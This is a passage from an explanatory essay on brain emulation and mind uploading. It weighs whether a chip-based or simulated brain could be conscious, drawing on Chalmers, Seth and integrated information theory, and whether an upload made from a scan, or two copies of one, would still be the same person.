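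One objection is that people can be badly wrong about their experience. In a rare condition called Anton syndrome, people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that in such cases the person's reasoning is also impaired, whereas Anna's is not. But her reasoning is unimpaired only in the sense that her chips send the right signals, and sceptics doubt that this is enough for experience. The argument makes it harder to deny that the silicon brain is conscious, but it doesn't prove that it is, and Chalmers didn't claim that fading experience was logically impossible.

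Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, questions whether a chip could fully replace a neuron. In his account, a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive, and feelings arise from its predictions about things such as heartbeat and blood chemistry. Experience may therefore depend on being alive. He also argues that a neuron's signalling isn't separate from the processes that keep it alive. Some firing may help clear away waste, for example, and a chip has no such waste to clear. A chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be very like a living cell. A computer could simulate this chemistry without keeping anything alive.

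Seth presents this as a serious possibility and doesn't claim to have proved it. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, which fits his view. But until recently only living things could hold a conversation, so the sample is as limited as the one Turing complained about, when people judged all machines by the few they had seen. Neurons need metabolism to keep working, but that doesn't show that experience would need it in a system powered another way.

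*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, sets a different requirement. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause and effect. A simple device might have two parts, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every tick, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. If you cut the links between them, you can't predict either part's next state from its own past. In a second device, each part copies its own last state, so separating A from B changes nothing. Only the first device is integrated. The theory measures integration with a number, Φ, and a system with a Φ of zero has no experience.

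In this theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on how the computer's transistors affect one another, not on how the simulated neurons do. An ordinary processor is laid out very differently from a brain, and the theory's supporters calculate that its integration would be tiny whatever program it ran. They don't think consciousness requires living tissue, though. If each of Anna's chips took a neuron's place and had the same physical links to its neighbours, her silicon brain might be conscious, while a data centre running the same emulation would not be.

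Suppose a distant computer then takes over the chips' work, one chip at a time, and radios back the right signals. Anna behaves as before and still says that the apple is red, but on Tononi's theory her experience should disappear. Chalmers found this very hard to believe. Supporters of the theory accept it, and they cite the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to experience. They explain this by its lack of the right kind of connections. Critics reply that the theory implies consciousness in systems where it is far too implausible. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing interesting, would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

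If Seth or Tononi is right, no program on an ordinary computer will have experiences. That would rule out, in principle, a conscious upload on such a computer, but not an emulation that behaves like a person. This limit would also be hard to confirm. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, says that no theory of consciousness is yet complete enough for measurements of it to be trusted, and that one that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

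### Two copies from one scan

Even if Anna's upload is conscious, it may not be Anna. Suppose technicians destroy her brain while scanning it, then start two emulations from the scan. One wakes in a simulated red room and the other in a blue one. Both remember Anna's childhood and say they are Anna.

The person in the red room and the person in the blue room can't both be Anna, if being Anna means being one and the same person as the woman who went in for the scan. If both were Anna, they would be the same person as each other. But they are plainly two people, because they see different things and one could be switched off while the other carried on. The scan also gives no reason to say that one of them is Anna rather than the other.

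Some philosophers conclude that neither upload is Anna, because a person is a living body or needs the same brain to survive. On that view, she died during the scan, and making only one upload wouldn't have saved her. Lienkaemper seems to hold a similar view. She told the McGovern Institute that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that she wouldn't be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer.

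Others think that a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, provided there is only one successor. Anna would then survive as a single upload but die if there were two. But this makes her survival depend on whether a technician in another building starts a second copy. David Lewis avoided this by saying that when a person divides, two people were there from the beginning, sharing a body until they separated. This is logically consistent, but it means that we can't know how many people Anna was before the scan until we know how many copies somebody later made.

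Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that when we hope to survive, we should care whether someone in the future will have our memories, intentions and character through the right kind of connection to us, rather than whether that person will be us. If Anna is uploaded twice, two people will have this connection to her, which can hardly be as bad for her as no one having it. Many people find this hard to accept about their own future.

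The question is even harder if the scan leaves Anna unharmed. She gets up from the scanner while the upload starts on a computer across the room. Nearly everybody would say that the woman by the scanner is Anna and the upload is a copy. If she then died of something unrelated, it would be strange to say that the copy had become her. This suggests that an upload from a destructive scan is also only a copy, since the upload itself is the same in both cases. Chalmers, writing about uploading in 2010, took this argument seriously, but he thought gradual replacement had a better chance of preserving the person, because there is no moment at which Anna stops and a copy starts.

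In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 54% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would die, and about 27% that the person would survive. Better engineering wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both of Anna's uploads could be perfectly accurate, with her memories and her taste in coffee, and no further scan or test of either would show whether she had survived.
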